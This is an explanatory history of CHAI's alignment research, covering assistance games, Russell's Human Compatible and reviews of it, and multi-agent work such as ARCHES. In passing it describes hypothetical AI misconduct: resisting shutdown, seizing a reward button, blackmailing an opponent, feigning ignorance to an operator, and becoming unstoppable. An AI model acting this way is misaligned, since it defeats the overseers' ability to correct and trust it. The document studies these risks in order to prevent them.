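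Shah included the essay in the sequence even though he thought following norms was probably not a case of narrow value learning. A reader described the differences, and Shah agreed. Norms mostly forbid things and leave many actions open, so there is no single best way to comply with them. They also belong to groups. A driver may not care which side of the road people use, but a robot car should still use the same side as everyone else. Another reader liked the fact that a community's norms already combine the wishes of many people, so the machine doesn't have to work out how to combine them. A CIRL game has only one human, so it doesn't address this problem.

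Shah suggested two ways to teach norms to AI systems. An AI might learn them through narrow value learning in complex environments, as when a robot sees a clean carpet and infers that it shouldn't walk across it in muddy shoes. Alternatively, researchers could build on "ad hoc teamwork", in which an agent joins a team, such as a football team, without having practised with the other players, much as an AI would join human society.

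Shah's evidence that this might be easier than learning values is that people already do it fairly well, and that researchers can check a machine against many familiar examples. He claimed only that it was easier than ambitious value learning, not that it was easier than building a corrigible machine. Readers raised several difficulties:

- A robot that obeys a rule against entering private homes might leave someone to die in a burning flat.
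- Among people, a norm of saying interesting things does little harm. An AI with superhuman skill could follow the same norm and produce something that, in effect, hacks the human brain.
- A capable machine with a goal of its own may find a harmful plan that no existing rule forbids.

Shah thought the last of these was very likely if the norms were fixed, but might be manageable if they changed as fast as the world did. However, powerful AI might change the world very quickly, and people usually agree on new norms only after seeing what goes wrong. He also acknowledged that following norms may be hard to fit into current methods because it is not obviously an optimisation problem.

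Hadfield-Menell, another member of the center, had already written about norms with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. They compared an AI's objective to an employment contract, which never covers everything and relies on unwritten rules to fill the gaps, and argued that AI would have to follow norms to be aligned with human values. Shah instead claimed that following norms might be enough to avoid catastrophe, even without alignment to human values.

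### Dai's objection to narrow learning

Dai doubted that a machine could learn narrowly without knowing much about people's deeper values. A person guessing what someone else wants for dinner or from a business deal already has a fairly good idea of what humans ultimately care about. He asked how a machine in a novel situation could judge the relative value of two resources without at least a rough idea of what people would use them for.

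Shah accepted most of this. He expected the machine to learn that people don't want to die, that they probably prefer happiness to suffering, and that they probably want conscious experience to continue. It would use this knowledge to work out what they wanted in a particular case, but could not turn it into a function to maximise directly. Dai compared this to a human assistant, who knows roughly what his boss wants from life but doesn't set out to maximise it. On this view, narrow value learning would be a way of writing corrigibility as an algorithm. Shah said this described his position better than anything else so far, though it still felt slightly wrong in a way he couldn't identify.

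Shah's answer to Dai makes "narrow" a rather misleading word. He said he was imagining a machine about as good as a human at working out what people want, which would have to know a great deal about them. He had also written in his essay that the most general form of narrow value learning is equivalent to ambitious value learning plus a way of producing the behaviour it defines. The difference that matters for safety is whether the machine treats what it knows as a final objective or uses it to help with the task at hand and keeps listening.

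Shah also had a more modest hope, that research on narrow learning would influence the design of later systems even if nobody used its algorithms. He compared this research to Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths, which he could believe had shaped the design of the internet even though the internet doesn't use it. Dai complained that he had to ask questions to get Shah to state these hopes. Shah agreed that they belonged in the sequence and said he had left them out because they were much fuzzier than the rest.

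### Did Shah reject the center's framing?

In the interview, Shah said it was settled that nobody should use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a utility function and then optimise it for ever. He still thought the method was useful for getting decent behaviour in the short term. Even a household robot has to respect a huge number of preferences, such as not breaking vases, and inferring them seemed more robust to him than writing them down. He was less sure of another possible use, learning how people want a machine to extrapolate their values. He had not ruled out a machine that stays uncertain about the reward function and checks with people as it goes, which is close to what an assistance game describes.

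All of this is compatible with a modest reading of the center's work, since a CIRL game doesn't require the robot to learn a person's complete values. The center didn't treat the essays as an attack, either. In May 2019 it publicised a question session on them in *Rohin Shah Leads Q&A on the Value Learning Sequence* (2019), although a university group would probably publicise a student's work anyway.

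One of Shah's objections does apply to the CIRL game itself. He told the Future of Life Institute that inverse reinforcement learning starts from the premise that a person's values are real and timeless. Continually updating the estimate felt to him like patching "some fundamentally flawed paradigm". The CIRL game shares this premise because its θ is fixed. Hadfield-Menell treated the premise as a simplification that researchers could later relax, whereas Shah preferred a different starting point.

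Shah therefore rejected the ambitious reading and kept the center's tools, but he no longer used the assistance game to define an aligned machine. He instead used corrigibility in Christiano's sense, in which an AI is trying to help. Such an AI would leave people in control of any power or resources it had, and would ask them when their values might have changed. Reward uncertainty and norms were possible ways to build such an AI, and Shah was equally optimistic about Christiano's proposals for extending human reasoning with AI assistance. When the interviewer asked what researchers should be building instead, Shah described a machine that does what people want and stays under their control, and said he did not yet know the concrete details.

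## Human Compatible and Shah's review of it in 2019

In October 2019, eight months after Shah finished his essays, Russell published *Human Compatible*, which presents the center's approach to general readers. The book explains how AI works, why people could lose control of it, and how Russell would build it instead. He hoped it would also convince specialists to "rethink their fundamental assumptions". Shah, who was still a student at the center, reviewed the book in his newsletter that month.

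### The standard model

Russell objects to the definition AI researchers have generally used, that a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. People supply the objective and the machine works out how to meet it. He calls this the standard model, and his later article *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* traces it back to Aristotle, who wrote that we deliberate about means and not about ends. Other fields work the same way, with control theorists minimising a cost function, statisticians minimising an expected loss, and economists maximising utility, welfare or profit.

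Russell thinks that the definition suits people, because they are entitled to pursue their own objectives, but that applying it to machines was a mistake. The mistake does little harm while machines are weak, since their makers can reset them and try another objective. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), he said that giving the wrong objective to a machine more intelligent than people is like starting a chess match against it, which people would lose.

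In most of Russell's examples the objective is incomplete. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and forgot about his food and his daughter. A self-driving car whose only objective is to reach the airport has no reason to turn round when its passenger hears that his child is in hospital. A chess machine whose only objective was to win might hypnotise or blackmail its opponent, according to Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the latest edition of the textbook the vacuum robot example comes from. Almost any fixed objective gives a machine a reason to stay switched on, the problem examined in the off-switch game.

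Russell's main real-world example is the software that selects posts on social media to maximise clicks. He claims that it gradually changes what people like, because people with extreme views click more predictably. This would be striking if true, since the software has no model of politics or psychology. But he offers little evidence for it. On the podcast he said only that the algorithms "seem to have figured out" how to do this, and in the later article he supported the claim with a magazine piece he co-wrote.

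Russell thought the economic incentives to develop AI would make it very hard to halt research, so he proposed changing what researchers are trying to build instead. Rohin Shah reports Russell's estimate that if AI did almost all human work and raised everyone to the living standard of an American at the 88th percentile, world GDP would rise nearly tenfold. At a discount rate of 5% a year, that gain would be worth $13.5 quadrillion today.

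### Three principles and the game behind them

Russell wants researchers to aim for beneficial machines, meaning machines whose actions are likely to achieve *our* objectives. He sets out three principles for their designers, and Shah explains that each corresponds to a part of the assistance game.

| Russell's principle | In the assistance game | In Ann's kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| "The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." | Human and robot receive the same reward | Coffee counts when Ann drinks it |
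| "The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are." | Only the human observes θ, and the robot starts from a prior | The robot starts at even odds of coffee and tea |
| "The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior." | The robot updates its belief using the human model | The robot revises the odds when Ann makes coffee |

The standard model is a special case of this scheme. If the robot's prior puts all its probability on one θ, the robot has a fixed objective, and nothing Ann does will change that objective.

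Russell proposes a machine that learns about a person's preferences in order to serve that person better. It stops asking when the answer is no longer worth the interruption, as the drinks robot did at 95% confidence. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That’s a Problem* (2020) was therefore not quite right to describe learning about people's preferences as the machines' only goal.

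Russell uses "behavior" to mean everything people do and have done, including every book and film they have made and every order they give. In the standard model, an order becomes the machine's objective, but Russell treats it as evidence about what the person wants. His example comes from the Unix Consultant, a program by his Berkeley colleague Robert Wilensky that helped people manage their computers. A user might ask it to make more space on a disk. Deleting every file would do that, but the user presumably needs most of them, so the program should offer to empty the trash.

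Designers' choice of a reward function can also count as behaviour. In work that Shah summarises alongside the book, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers choose a reward function because it produces good results in the training environment. Suppose they train a robot to collect gold in a landscape of dirt and grass, then release it in one that also contains lava, to which the reward function gives no weight. Because there was no lava in training, any weight would have produced the same behaviour there, so the designers' choice leaves the robot uncertain about lava. If it also plans cautiously, it avoids the lava. Shah points out that the caution matters as much as the uncertainty, because the same robot would avoid pots of gold if it had never seen one in training.

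### What counts as a preference

The preferences in the first principle cover "everything you might care about, arbitrarily far into the future". They are preferences between complete future lives, and a single request expresses only a small part of them. On the podcast, Russell called a request for coffee a "local manifestation" of a much larger structure. Someone who asks for coffee would rather have it than not, but doesn't want the machine to kill anyone for it or walk 300 miles across a desert.

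Nobody can write this structure down in full, partly because people don't know all of it. Russell, for example, had never tried durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting, so he couldn't tell a machine whether he would like it.

Inferring people's preferences from their behaviour is also difficult, because people make mistakes. The Go champion Lee Sedol made losing moves against DeepMind's AlphaGo, but he did not want to lose. Asked about Armstrong's work, Russell accepted that behaviour alone can't rule out perverse explanations, such as that Garry Kasparov wanted to lose every chess game but was so bad at losing that he became world champion. Russell responded by assuming what he called minimal rationality, meaning that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one. Under this assumption, someone who picks a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal prefers the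 money.

Shah had suggested much the same assumption in his essays. It rules out the backwards Kasparov and may be enough for a kitchen robot. But people rarely face an obvious choice between two complete futures, so the assumption is least useful for inferring the preferences that Russell's definition adds to ordinary wants.

Russell also admits that people hardly ever choose among all their options, which in principle include every sequence of signals they could send to some 600 muscles from now until the heat death of the universe. They choose among the few options that their earlier commitments leave open. Shah used his own review as an example. While writing it, he did not consider becoming a fireman, and he had not calculated that writing would best satisfy his preferences. He wrote the summary as part of the newsletter, which was part of other plans. A robot that ignored such commitments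 might watch Ann make breakfast and wrongly infer that she had decided against trading shares.

A person may not have a single set of preferences. Psychologists distinguish the experiencing self, which lives through a holiday, from the remembering self, which judges it afterwards, and the two may disagree about whether it was a good one. Preferences also change, so it is unclear whether a machine should act on what Ann wants now if it can predict that she will want something else in ten years. Shah mentions that the machine could learn her preferences about how her preferences may change. The machine might also change them itself, since a person who wants less is easier to satisfy. The basic assistance game can't represent any of this because its θ stays fixed.

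A world with many people creates further problems. If everyone had a machine that served only its owner, selfish owners would gain, because their machines could use plans that a considerate owner would reject. In Russell's example, Harriet is running late for a meeting with Ivan, so her machine arranges for Ivan to be even later. Laws might forbid such tricks, but Russell expects a superintelligent machine to find loopholes. A machine that weighed everyone's welfare equally would leave its owner to help people in greater need, for example in Somalia, so nobody would buy one.

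Shah was less worried about loopholes. He agreed that laws would fail if one person suddenly had a superintelligent AI. But he thought that if everyone had one, people might go on penalising antisocial behaviour much as they do now. In his view, the outcome would depend on whether AI made it easier to break norms or to catch those who broke them.

### What "provably beneficial" would mean

One reader of the review admitted to having been confused by the promise of "provably beneficial" systems in the center's mission statement, and quoted Russell's description of the sort of theorem he hopes for. The theorem would specify a machine's components, how they connect to each other and to the environment, and which internal rewards their learning algorithms optimise. It would then show that, with very high probability, the machine's behaviour is very nearly as valuable to humans as the best that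 any machine with the same computational and physical capabilities could achieve. This would have to remain true however intelligent the components became.

A machine covered by such a theorem could still do harm, because even the best possible machine of limited power can have bad luck. For example, a robot might be right to be 95% sure that a box contains rubbish, and still end up recycling someone's letters. Russell doesn't ask for a proof of optimal behaviour, because optimal behaviour is almost certainly impossible to compute.

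A proof also depends on its assumptions. Russell gives the example of an engineer who calculates the forces in a structure as if its beams were rigid. Real steel bends, but the engineer can trust the result if the calculated forces would bend it only slightly. In cryptography, security proofs can fail because attackers exploit something the proof leaves out, such as how long a device takes to do its calculations. Russell expects proofs about AI to have a similar weakness, because they usually treat the machine's thinking as separate from the physical world. The machine is part of that world and might alter its own workings.

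Russell wrote that researchers were still a long way from proving any such theorem about truly intelligent machines in the real world. His later article lists results about assistance games, one of which is that a robot that solves the game has non-negative value to the human. This result depends on certain assumptions about the robot's prior, including which reward functions it allows. These assumptions fail under misspecification, and nobody can show that they are nearly true, whereas the engineer can show this for the assumptions about the beam.

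### Shah's review and how AI would be built

Shah enjoyed the book and agreed with much of it, "especially the conceptual switch" from intelligent machines to beneficial ones. He then concentrated on his disagreements, many of which he traced to the question of how people will build powerful AI.

Russell expected progress to depend on conceptual breakthroughs in how machines understand language and common sense, build on accumulated knowledge, discover hierarchies of actions, and decide what to think about next. Shah could imagine powerful AI emerging from learning alone, without anyone first solving these problems. He thought this belief was implicit in the research at OpenAI and DeepMind.

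Shah's review implied that Russell had left out a large part of the problem. His first example was inner alignment, which concerns whether a trained system pursues the objective it was trained on. He thought this problem applied only to agents produced by learning algorithms, and so probably not to the AI that Russell had in mind. He also thought the book gave the impression that, with one human and one robot, safety requires only the right objective. He expected robustness and transparency, which other students at the center were working on, to matter as well.

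Russell discusses systems that nobody understands in only one paragraph, which another reader quoted under the review. He writes that the task is fortunately not to take a highly intelligent machine and work out how to control it, because "if that were the task, we would be toast." Such a machine, he says, might as well have come from outer space. He applies similar reasoning to copying a human brain into a computer and to evolving programs by simulation, and dismisses both as obviously bad ideas. The paragraph doesn't mention deep learning.

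In reply to a comment, Shah described the kind of AI for which the plan in the book would make sense. He stressed that the book had inspired this model but that Russell had not proposed it. It has these features:

- The system represents its beliefs and plans explicitly and reasons roughly by Bayes' rule.
- Planning and causal reasoning are separate algorithms that researchers can read and inspect.
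- Deep learning supplies only low-level inputs, as vision does for a person. Nobody worries that their eyesight will take over.
- Better algorithms, not huge amounts of computing power, make the system capable, so it is cheap to run.

With such a system, the designers would only have to make sure that the algorithms they wrote had the right aim. The problem of inner alignment would not arise, and they could ignore adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a neural network. They would still have to avoid misspecification and keep the computation manageable, and Russell's expandable prior is meant to help with both.

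Shah had described what he expected instead in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, two months before the book appeared. He very tentatively gave a 50% chance of human-level general AI within two decades, and a 30% to 40% chance that it would come from essentially current techniques. If both happened, he thought it 70% likely that the trained system would itself be an optimiser, searching for ways to reach a goal of its own.

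He also doubted that such a system would divide neatly into an objective and an intelligence that serves it. In his account, a neural network trained by reward learns to follow a collection of rules of thumb that tended to earn reward. Like Christiano, he pointed to evolution, which did not make reproduction people's goal. A designer applying Russell's first principle to such a system would have nowhere to put the objective, and could only train the system and hope that it turned out to care about human preferences.

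Shah nonetheless guessed in the same interview that there was roughly a 90% chance that AI would not cause extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from researchers concerned about the long-term future. He thought systems without a separate objective might be easier to correct, though he wasn't sure. The most capable systems built since then are trained neural networks, as he expected, and in 2022 he again raised deep learning as an objection to assistance games.

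Shah's other main doubt would apply even to the AI he had reconstructed. Russell's approach needs a model that links human behaviour to human preferences, and Shah thought this sounded "extremely hard to get completely right". An imperfect model might be enough, since a machine that is uncertain about the reward accepts shutdown and people can fix mistakes as they appear, but this was not obvious to him. Carey's games give a reason for doubt, because the robot decides whether to accept shutdown using the same model that contains the mistake.

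A reader added that a machine might predict people's behaviour well without using concepts such as "human" or "killed". It could then attribute undesirable values to the people it was observing, and nothing they did would contradict it. Shah said he would call this an incorrect belief about the reward. The reader was uneasy about the word "incorrect" because it suggests that more observation would fix the belief.

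### Turner's alternative

Alex Turner, who had spent two summers at the center, reviewed the book shortly before Shah did. His *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”* (2019) praised it as a way to reach both the public and AI researchers, but he was less convinced by Russell's plan. Like Shah, he asked what happens once a machine has learned all it can, and he doubted that anyone could get a good enough account of human mistakes. He still thought it would be silly to dismiss a research programme because it had unsolved problems. He worried most that the plan needs "component after component" to be right enough, and that an error in any of them could be disastrous.

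One such component is the machine's representation of the person whose preferences it should learn. Ann's robot has to find Ann in its own model of the world, which doesn't exist yet when the designers write the instruction. Even if they fix part of the model so that they can point to her, the robot may later reorganise it to make better predictions. If the pointer ends up on Ann together with the phone that finishes her sentences, the robot will work out the preferences of something that isn't Ann. Turner feared that small errors of this sort could lead to tragedy.

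Turner preferred Christiano's idea of approval-directed agents. Such an agent predicts how highly a person would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. Turner thought that errors in these predictions would make the agent less useful but would almost certainly not make it act against people.

A commenter replied that this design also needs a model of the person and a definition of "considering it at length", so it wasn't obviously more robust. Turner answered that developers could train the predictor on examples of approval without locating anyone, and that the machine would degrade gracefully if the predictor was poor. This was an intuition, unsupported by experiment. It is also doubtful because a machine that always takes the highest-rated of many actions will tend to find the ones its predictor overrates, which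 is Goodhart's law again. Another commenter noted that if the machine discovered something its operator would rather it didn't know, it would have an incentive to feign ignorance.

In a note he later added to his review, Turner rejects its assumption that a reward function specifies a system's goal. He now thinks of rewards as shaping a system during training, which is close to what Shah told AI Impacts.

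Both reviewers had to guess at parts of the plan. Turner suspected that Russell had more to say than would fit in a popular book. The commenter who questioned approval-directed agents wondered why Russell had not described his agenda in more technical detail, and claimed that even graduate students at the center apparently knew little about it. Someone replied that Russell had spent much of his time talking to academics and policymakers and writing the book.

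### Does Russell want machines to learn all of a person's values?

Shah had argued against ambitious value learning, but much of what Russell writes sounds like a proposal for it. His machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of preferences that extend over a person's whole future. Its prior gives some probability to every logically possible preference. The theorem he hopes for compares the machine with the best possible one. He also does not think that people can make AI safe by restricting it to narrow tasks. On the podcast he pointed out that Yann LeCun developed convolutional neural networks for a system that read cheques, and that they became a very general technique.

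Yet Russell told the Future of Life Institute that the goal is not "to just put in the right objective", which he thought was fundamentally impossible. The machine he proposes has to be useful while it is still unsure of the objective, so it asks permission and lets people switch it off. He also doesn't seem to require it to get every value right. Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, which prints some of his replies to critics, includes the argument that machines could resolve most moral dilemmas wrongly without catastrophic results, since human survival is not a moral dilemma.

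Russell therefore wants the machine to learn about all of a person's values, but he doesn't want people to wait until it has finished and then hand over control. Shah told Dai he had something similar in mind, a machine that knows a great deal about what people want and keeps listening. But Russell's machine maximises expected value over all the reward functions it has not ruled out, whereas Shah did not want the machine to turn what it knew into a function to maximise.

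Russell's position also depends on how long the uncertainty lasts, and in his second principle he says only that the machine is uncertain "initially". Yudkowsky's objection starts from the premise that a machine with nothing more to learn can treat the average of the possible objectives as fixed, and Russell accepts this premise in the later article.

When the drinks robot is 82% sure that Ann prefers coffee, its average objective gives 0.82 for coffee and 0.18 for tea. If Ann can't be reached, it pours coffee, as would a robot programmed with those two fixed numbers. If she is in the next room, asking her is worth 0.9, which is more than 0.82, so the uncertain robot asks. The robot with fixed numbers would not ask, because no answer could change them. The two robots act differently only when there is still something to learn that is worth the trouble of finding out.

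Machines may have something left to learn about people's preferences for a long time, since preferences change and some, like Russell's opinion of durian, haven't formed yet. Russell also gave a reason for deference that doesn't depend on uncertainty. He said that people value making their own choices, so it might be wrong for machines to run a government even if they would reduce crime and improve health. A machine that understood this would sometimes hold back, as parents do when they tell a child to tie her own shoelaces. In the off-switch example, valuing autonomy has the same effect as the penalty k that Ann attaches to being bypassed, which gave even a robot without uncertainty some reason to wait. But the machine has to learn how much autonomy matters to people, and Russell warned that if it got this wrong, they might lose their autonomy too gradually to notice.

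## The mid-2020 exchange over what the center's agenda was

In mid-2020 Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher from outside the center, attended CHAI's annual workshop, held online because of the pandemic. He then wrote a short account of the center's technical agenda as he understood it. Rohin Shah called it a great summary, made some corrections in the comments, and argued with Flint about what it means to help something.

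### From one handover to a continuing exchange

Flint started from what Russell calls the standard model. In a search problem, a person supplies a map of possible moves, a cost for each move and a goal, and the machine finds the route with the lowest total cost. In supervised learning, a person supplies labelled examples and the machine finds a function that extends them to new cases. In both cases, the machine receives all the information it will get about the objective before it starts.

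Flint took the center's basic insight to be that people don't have to give a machine all the information about what they want at the start. They could keep supplying information while the machine works, by correcting it, answering its questions or letting it watch them. He used "assistance game" for any arrangement in which the machine has to find out what the person wants as well as do it. He treated the standard model as the special case in which all the information arrives at the start.

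On this reading, CIRL is only one instance of the idea. Flint had met people who thought of CHAI as the CIRL lab, and he wanted to correct them. He described CIRL as an approach to one kind of game, in which a person demonstrates a task and has a reason to demonstrate it informatively. Shah valued CIRL more broadly, as a mathematical formulation of the assistance game for decisions made over time. He considered the results about teaching interesting examples of what the formalism can do, but not central to alignment, and said a paper making the case for the formalism was on its way.

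Russell's description that September was close to Flint's. In *2020 Progress Report*, Russell (2020) calls the assistance game "one particular formal instantiation" of his book's new model for AI, in which the machine receives information about preferences while it runs. He planned to rebuild search, game-playing, logical planning and other branches of AI to allow for uncertain objectives. He doubted that most researchers would give up the standard model without convincing evidence that the new one could replace it in practice.

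Flint also wondered whether reinforcement learning already counts as an assistance game. In the early literature, a person was supposed to watch the machine and reward it as it learned, which would keep giving it information about what she wanted. He concluded that modern reinforcement learning looks more like the old arrangement, because the rewards usually come from a program written in advance. He added that these agents aren't really uncertain about what the person wants. They act to maximise reward, and will take control of the reward signal if they can.

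The second reason matters more, because it applies even when a live person gives the rewards. If Ann presses a button whenever her robot brings the right drink, a robot that maximises presses has a reason to press the button itself. An assistance-game robot treats each press as evidence about what Ann likes, and would learn nothing from a press it made itself. So a continuing exchange isn't enough to make an assistance game. The machine also has to treat rewards as evidence, just as Russell wants it to treat orders.

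### Helping a rainforest

Flint thought the new model still made one strong assumption, that both the person and the machine have objectives. He asked what it would mean to build a machine that assists a rainforest. Its plants and animals spend much of their energy competing with one another, so it is hard to see the forest as pursuing a single aim. Yet felling all the trees would clearly harm the forest, and preventing this would protect it.

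Flint argued that people, like machines, are only approximately agents. Describing either as pursuing goals is useful at a certain level of detail but breaks down on a closer look. An AI with a detailed enough model of the world would eventually find its own hardware in that model and begin to predict its own behaviour. He expected trouble if its designers had assumed throughout that it was an agent and left it "no line of retreat".

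Shah replied that every system anyone builds will be misspecified somewhere, so he wanted to know exactly how this error would make a machine misbehave. Flint thought that was fair and hoped to write more about it. He also pointed out that researchers use the agent model both in their own thinking about AI, where they can revise it as needed, and in the AI's model of a human, where it will stay fixed unless the algorithm allows for revision.

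Shah himself gave changing preferences as one case that a strict agent model handles badly. A machine could record that someone preferred sweet things from 2000 to 2010 and healthy things from 2010 to 2020, but that rule might not predict what she will want in 2021.

The rainforest example did not persuade him, though. He thought that "helping X" makes sense only if we see X as pursuing a goal. He could make sense of helping a rainforest only by working out what the forest was "trying to do". Someone might instead mean doing what environmentalists want, but that would be helping the environmentalists rather than the forest.

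Flint offered some harder cases. Economic advice can help a country without simply helping each of its citizens. Anyone can help a tree by watering it, cleaning parasites off the bark and cutting away dead branches, but Flint asked whether a tree has goals. Shah said that a tree takes in water and produces fruit and seeds, which would not happen at random, so helping it means making it more successful at this. A country is so complicated that its goal is hard to work out, but money and military power are useful for almost any goal, so providing them is a reasonable shortcut.

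Shah then restated his claim using a broader idea from another of Flint's essays. He said we can help anything we see as an optimising system, roughly something that tends to bring about certain outcomes, whether or not it has beliefs and a utility function. He thought only the present mathematics of the center's agenda depended on strict agents, and he would not be surprised if someone could generalise it. Flint found this plausible and very encouraging.

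The restatement works better for the tree than for the rainforest, because a beetle that eats the tree is also good at feeding and reproducing. A machine would still have to decide whose success counts as the forest's. Flint still thought avoiding agent models altogether was more promising than relying on one that fits badly, but he admitted he didn't know how to do it.

### Knowing what people want and caring about it

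Another commenter worried that helping a human might be almost as confused an idea as helping a rainforest, since people can write down their goals and notice inconsistencies in them, but not very reliably. Shah accepted that the idea becomes fuzzy in extreme situations, but thought it shouldn't be too hard to do some good for something agent-like without causing massive harm. He thought the difficulty was motivating a machine to help. He expected researchers around MIRI to agree, since they often said that an AI would know what people wanted but wouldn't care.

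Shah accepted Flint's criticism for designs that build in a false assumption. It would be correct if the plan were to literally run an optimal pair of CIRL policies, most obviously because CIRL's reward function is fixed. But Shah saw no reason for an intelligent AI to have this flaw by default.

Shah's reply is very close to the intent-based view. He had already called motivation the urgent half of Christiano's problem, and here he treats understanding people as a matter of competence that will probably improve as AI does. A capable AI could learn that people's values change, just as it learns other things about them. But it also has to use what it learns on people's behalf, and Shah doesn't explain here how to make it do so.

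Shah added that the problem would look more serious to someone who thought safety required defining everything formally and proving theorems about the definitions. He suggested that he might differ from the MIRI researchers on this. But Russell also hoped for theorems about provably beneficial machines, so Flint's criticism applies more strongly to Russell's plan than to Shah's. Russell accepted part of the criticism, writing that a full theory of provably beneficial AI would need a better account of machines whose own computations are part of the world they act on. He hoped to work on this with MIRI. He also called the assumption of stable preferences "Version 0" of the model and warned that machines built on it might freely modify what people want.

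### ARCHES and a world with many AI systems

Shah's first correction was that Flint had described the agenda Russell talked about most, while people at the center also did other work, especially on situations with several humans or several AI systems. He pointed to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, which Andrew Critch had published that summer with David Krueger of the University of Montreal. *ARCHES* examines 29 research directions for their possible effect on the risk of human extinction and includes a warning about the side effects of each. One of these directions is preference learning, which includes CIRL.

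Critch and Krueger's central concept is prepotence. An AI technology is prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and no group of people could stop or reverse the change. This doesn't require superintelligence. A virus can kill an animal by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond, and machines that replicated fast enough might overwhelm people in a similar way. Humans can survive only within narrow limits of temperature, air, water and food, so Critch and Krueger argue that most large, unstoppable changes to the planet would be fatal unless someone had taken care to make them safe.

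In ARCHES, Andrew Critch and David Krueger doubt that solving alignment for one person and one machine is enough. Once somebody can safely delegate work to a powerful AI, other people will want a share of the control, its makers will want to sell copies, and competitors will want to build their own. The resulting systems may then interact in ways nobody planned, as competing firms' trading programs did in the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. In one of their scenarios, a company runs a powerful AI that lacks one crucial ability, and another group publishes an algorithm that supplies it. The AI acquires the algorithm and becomes unstoppable, although neither group alone built an unstoppable system. CIRL and Christiano's definition each describe one machine's relation to one person, so neither addresses such coordination failures.

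People might manage to coordinate without new technical work. Critch and Krueger note that every country joined the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, which dates from 1987, only 14 years after the danger was discovered. They argue that it would be wise to prepare in case coordination over AI fails, though they don't predict that it will.

ARCHES also differs from Russell's plan in its aim. It leaves "provably beneficial" undefined because people's preferences are ill-defined, changeable and in conflict, and it argues that human survival should be easier to agree on. It also avoids assuming that AI systems are agents, an assumption Flint had criticised, so at least one person at the center was already working without it. ARCHES defines an AI system as any collection of automated decision-making units, and it treats humans as the ones who delegate.

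### Several people and one robot

Russell thought the game with one human and one robot could also represent humanity and its machines, with each side treated as a single player. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, July 2020), which he and Hadfield-Menell co-wrote, models the humans separately. One robot serves several people with different preferences and tries to maximise the sum of their rewards. Critch joined the group for a December follow-up with the same main title (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020).

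With several people, the game is no longer fully cooperative. The robot serves the group, but each person would prefer it to serve them alone, so they may have a reason to mislead it. Suppose a robot sets the heating to the average of what two people seem to want. Ben wants 24 degrees and Ann wants 20, so if both are honest, they get 22. If Ann instead acts as though she wants 16, she gets the 20 degrees she wants.

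A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard implies that design can't remove this problem in general. Any method of collective decision gives someone a reason to act strategically, unless it allows only two outcomes or lets one person decide. Fickinger and colleagues show that this applies to learning from demonstrations when the demonstrations matter little compared with what the robot does afterwards. They also wrote a program that plays one of two simulated people on a small grid. The program did best by behaving honestly when the other person's preferences were similar to its own, but when their preferences were opposed, it did better by taking a path it would not otherwise have chosen.

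In the "bandit apprentice" game, people lose more reward by lying about their preferences. They take turns operating a robot by remote control, each time choosing from a fixed set of options. Each person knows what every option is worth to her and receives that reward when she chooses it. The robot sees only her choice. It then either picks the next operator or acts on its own, and it tries to find the option with the highest total value to the group.

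This is hard even if everyone is honest. Suppose the robot makes one drink for two people to share. Ann values coffee at 0.6 and tea at 0.4, while Ben values juice at 0.6 and tea at 0.4. Tea is best for the pair, with a total of 0.8 against 0.6 for either alternative, but if both always choose their favourite, the robot never sees anyone choose tea. Fickinger and colleagues propose that the robot carry out each of a person's choices only once, so that she works down her list. This reveals the order of her preferences but not their strength, so the robot can still miss the best option, although there is a limit on how badly it can do.

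Suppose each person has T turns and the robot then acts once. Someone who misleads the robot on a fraction f of her turns loses at least f × T × Δ, where Δ is the gap in value between her favourite option and the next best. The most she can gain by influencing the robot is R, the value of her favourite. Lying that often therefore leaves her worse off than honesty once T is greater than R/(fΔ). For Ann, R is 0.6 and Δ is 0.2, so if she has more than 30 turns, misleading the robot on over a tenth of them is worse for her than always being honest.

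Making people live with the option they vote for, even for one turn, reduces how often they gain by lying. Suppose three people vote on three options, the most popular wins, and a random draw settles ties. Each person's values for the options add up to 1. If one of the others votes for Ann's second choice and the other for her third, an honest vote produces a three-way tie, worth ⅓ to her on average. Voting for her second choice would make it win, so she gains by lying if she values that option at more than ⅓. This is true for a third of all possible preferences. If she also has to live for one turn with the option she votes for, the share falls to a ninth, according to Fickinger and colleagues. For example, someone who values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 would lie in an ordinary vote but not in this one.

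Fickinger and colleagues' real-world example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. They argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive posts have consequences. That is plausible, but people at work also hide preferences they are entitled to have, so the chatbot would partly learn what their employers tolerate.

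The remedy also weakens as the robot becomes more powerful. It works when people care much more about their own actions than about what the robot will do, but they would care much more about the decisions of an AI that shaped the rest of their lives. In the December paper's grid simulation, the strategic player had an incentive to be honest only when it weighted its own demonstration about a hundred times as heavily as the robot's behaviour.

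## The 2020 case for assistance over reward learning

The paper Shah had promised Flint was *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, which he wrote with nine others, including Abbeel, Dragan and Russell. It compares reward learning and assistance as ways for a machine to use what people tell or show it.

Shah presented the paper on 12 December 2020 at a workshop at NeurIPS, the conference formerly called NIPS. The workshop's programme, *Cooperative AI* (2020), lists it as one of four spotlight talks. The workshop's papers were non-archival, so they could still be submitted elsewhere. Shah later explained the argument at length on TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning. He said the idea was not new, since Fern and colleagues and the CIRL paper had already proposed the models. He wanted to explain why he liked them better than other things the field could be doing.

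### Two modules or one policy

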